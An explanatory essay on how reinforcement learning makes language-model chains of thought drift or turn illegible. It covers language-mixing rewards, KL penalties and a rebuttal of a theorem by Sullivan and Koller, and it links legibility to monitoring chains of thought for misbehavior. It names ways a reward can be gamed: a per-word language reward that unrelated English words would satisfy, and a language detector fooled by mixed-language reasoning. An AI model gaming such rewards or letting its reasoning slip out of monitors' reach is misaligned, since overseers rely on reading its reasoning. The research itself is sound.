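R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the pretrained model, which was trained on text in several languages.

A weak penalty toward such a model does little to prevent switching. Suppose the anchor continues in English a thousand times as often as it switches to Chinese. Under a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.001, switching becomes more likely than staying in English if it raises the average reward by 0.007, or seven more correct answers in a thousand. DeepSeek put the k3 estimator in the loss, where it acts like a forward KL penalty, so a gain of 0.002 is enough. Replacing the anchor lowers the threshold further.

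For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the developers began with supervised training on thousands of readable examples. They took correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style, using the language of the question. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. It depends only on the language of each word, so if the target language is English, a string of unrelated English words would earn the full reward.

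Language detectors can fail too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained Qwen3 models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. For comparison, they reproduced an earlier method, M-Thinker, which combines a language check on the whole response with a second model's judgment of how well the reasoning aligns across languages. On a Thai probability question, their M-Thinker model mixed Thai, English and Chinese throughout its reasoning, often within a single line. It reached the correct answer, and the detector rated the response as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995.

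Their own method, PCS, checks the language of each line separately. It gives correct answers a small bonus if enough lines are in the target language, and raises the required share from 10% to as much as 95% during training. The table shows their results on MMATH, a set of mathematics problems, averaged over the five languages.

| Training | Accuracy, 4B model | Lines in target language, 4B | Accuracy, 8B model | Lines in target language, 8B |
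|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 32.9% | 1.0% | 40.0% | 7.3% |
| Added bonus for the whole response's language | 26.8% | 93.3% | 31.8% | 98.2% |
| M-Thinker | 35.2% | 86.4% | 38.8% | 93.6% |
| PCS | 33.0% | 97.5% | 38.3% | 97.6% |

The simple language bonus lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. PCS didn't lower accuracy in the smaller model and lowered it by less than 2 points in the larger one, so how much accuracy is lost by keeping to one language depends heavily on the method. PCS also started from different supervised examples, which may account for part of its advantage.

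### Illegible reasoning and a faulty server

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models. Three open models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before giving a coherent final answer. The Claude models' chains of thought were more legible.

For R1, however, much of the nonsense seems to have come from the provider hosting the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post on LessWrong, repeated the experiment with the same code and a different provider. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible its reasoning was.

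| Measure | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

On the questions where the original run's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second provider's. If training had taught R1 a useful private language, a provider that ran the model properly should have produced more of it, not less. Jose replied that the post was convincing and that faulty setups had contaminated the results. Jose thought the QwQ results were less affected but was not confident.

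The post distinguishes R1's errors from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which starts out odd but readable and soon becomes hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller quote GPT-5 writing "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in its reasoning during an evaluation by the organization METR. They also give a much milder example from Claude models, which may write "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" when they mean that only owners can merge.

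### Whether less drift must mean less reward

Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome rewards put no limit on drift, defined as the forward KL from human language to the policy. They take the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and put the correct answer after it. A policy can produce this response more and more often without losing reward, while its drift grows without limit.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. The best policy always gives the correct answer, while people sometimes give other answers, so its drift is infinite. Any policy with finite drift can therefore get a higher reward by moving slightly toward the best one. They conclude that developers cannot constrain drift without constraining performance. This matters for safety because researchers read chains of thought to detect misbehavior.

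The theorem is correct, but its definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Let h be the share of human responses that reach the correct answer, and p the policy's success rate. The smallest possible drift is

h · ln(h/p) + (1 − h) · ln( (1 − h)/(1 − p) )

A policy reaches this minimum by reasoning exactly as people do when they arrive at the same answer, differing only in how often it gets the answer right. The table shows the minimum drift in nats per response.

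| Policy's success rate | People succeed 90% of the time | People succeed 10% of the time | People succeed once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 | 12.11 | 13.82 |

Drift goes to infinity as the success rate approaches 100%, as the theorem requires, but very slowly. On a problem people solve once in a million attempts, each tenfold reduction in errors adds only 2.3 nats. Every chain of thought could still be one a person would write, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reasoning must become illegible.

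Sullivan and Koller accept that changed answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they still count this as language drift. They argue that if a policy wrote typical human reasoning followed by a correct answer to a problem that people usually get wrong, its words would have changed their meaning. This is true if the policy keeps the typical reasoning, but not if it writes the rare correct human solutions. The theorem also assumes that people would produce every possible text with nonzero probability. This is harder to assess for problems that nobody has solved, because nobody knows what human solutions to them would look like, and a model may find an unreadable solution first.

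Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that they do not establish how steeply reward falls as drift is limited, and that their experiments do not test this theorem. They cite the drop in performance from R1's language reward as consistent with the theorem. The PCS results suggest that at least part of such a drop comes from how developers impose the constraint.

### Three small models on school mathematics

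Their experiments compare RLVR with supervised training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with written solutions. They trained three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each method. These models are weak enough that GSM8K, an easy test, can stand in for a novel task.

To measure legibility, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points and gave each partial chain to three other small language models, without the question. These readers had to predict the trained model's answer, whether or not it was correct. In a second test, the readers were models trained from the same starting point by the same method but with different random seeds.

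The last two columns of the table compare RLVR with supervised training at similar accuracy, using the area between their legibility curves. Negative values mean the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training. For accuracy before training, a problem counts as correct if the model's first or last answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to models trained the same way |
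|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less legible than supervised training did, but not Qwen's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of discovering new behavior. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer instead of generating another question. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the starting model when possible.

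Llama and Gemma models trained from different seeds also had trouble following each other's chains of thought. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction, so a model trained on the same data may be a poor monitor.

The reasoning was still mostly readable English, but some words and symbols had lost their usual meaning. When a problem asked for the price of grooming a dog, a Llama model referred to "the total cost of the dog". On another problem, it wrote "2 fewer than 25" as "2 - 25 = 23" and still gave the correct answer. A reward based only on the final number does not correct either fault.

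The three models differ in other ways besides how new the task was to them, so the novelty explanation remains tentative. The legibility test also compares RLVR with supervised training on tidy human solutions, not with the same model before training, so some of the gap could come from supervised training making the reasoning easier to follow.

### Testing a KL penalty on readable reasoning

Sullivan and Koller trained with DAPO and list no KL coefficient among their settings, so their RLVR runs probably had no KL penalty. The results show what can happen without a penalty, but not whether one would have kept Llama's reasoning legible or how much it would have reduced accuracy. Testing this would require measuring both legibility and accuracy in otherwise identical runs at several values of β.

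Wang and colleagues come closer to such a test. They found that a KL penalty toward the initial model slowed the change of language, so they replaced the anchor whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2 and set β to 0.001. Performance fell substantially when they removed both the penalty and the replacements, but they did not test the two separately or measure readability in that experiment. The anchor was also a recent version of the policy, so staying close to it would not necessarily preserve the original language.

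Supervised training before RLVR may help more. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether a separate verifier can reach the same answer from that reasoning. It finds that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either property, but that both improve during RLVR if supervised training comes first. It also tests rewarding both properties directly, which developers can do with or without a KL penalty.
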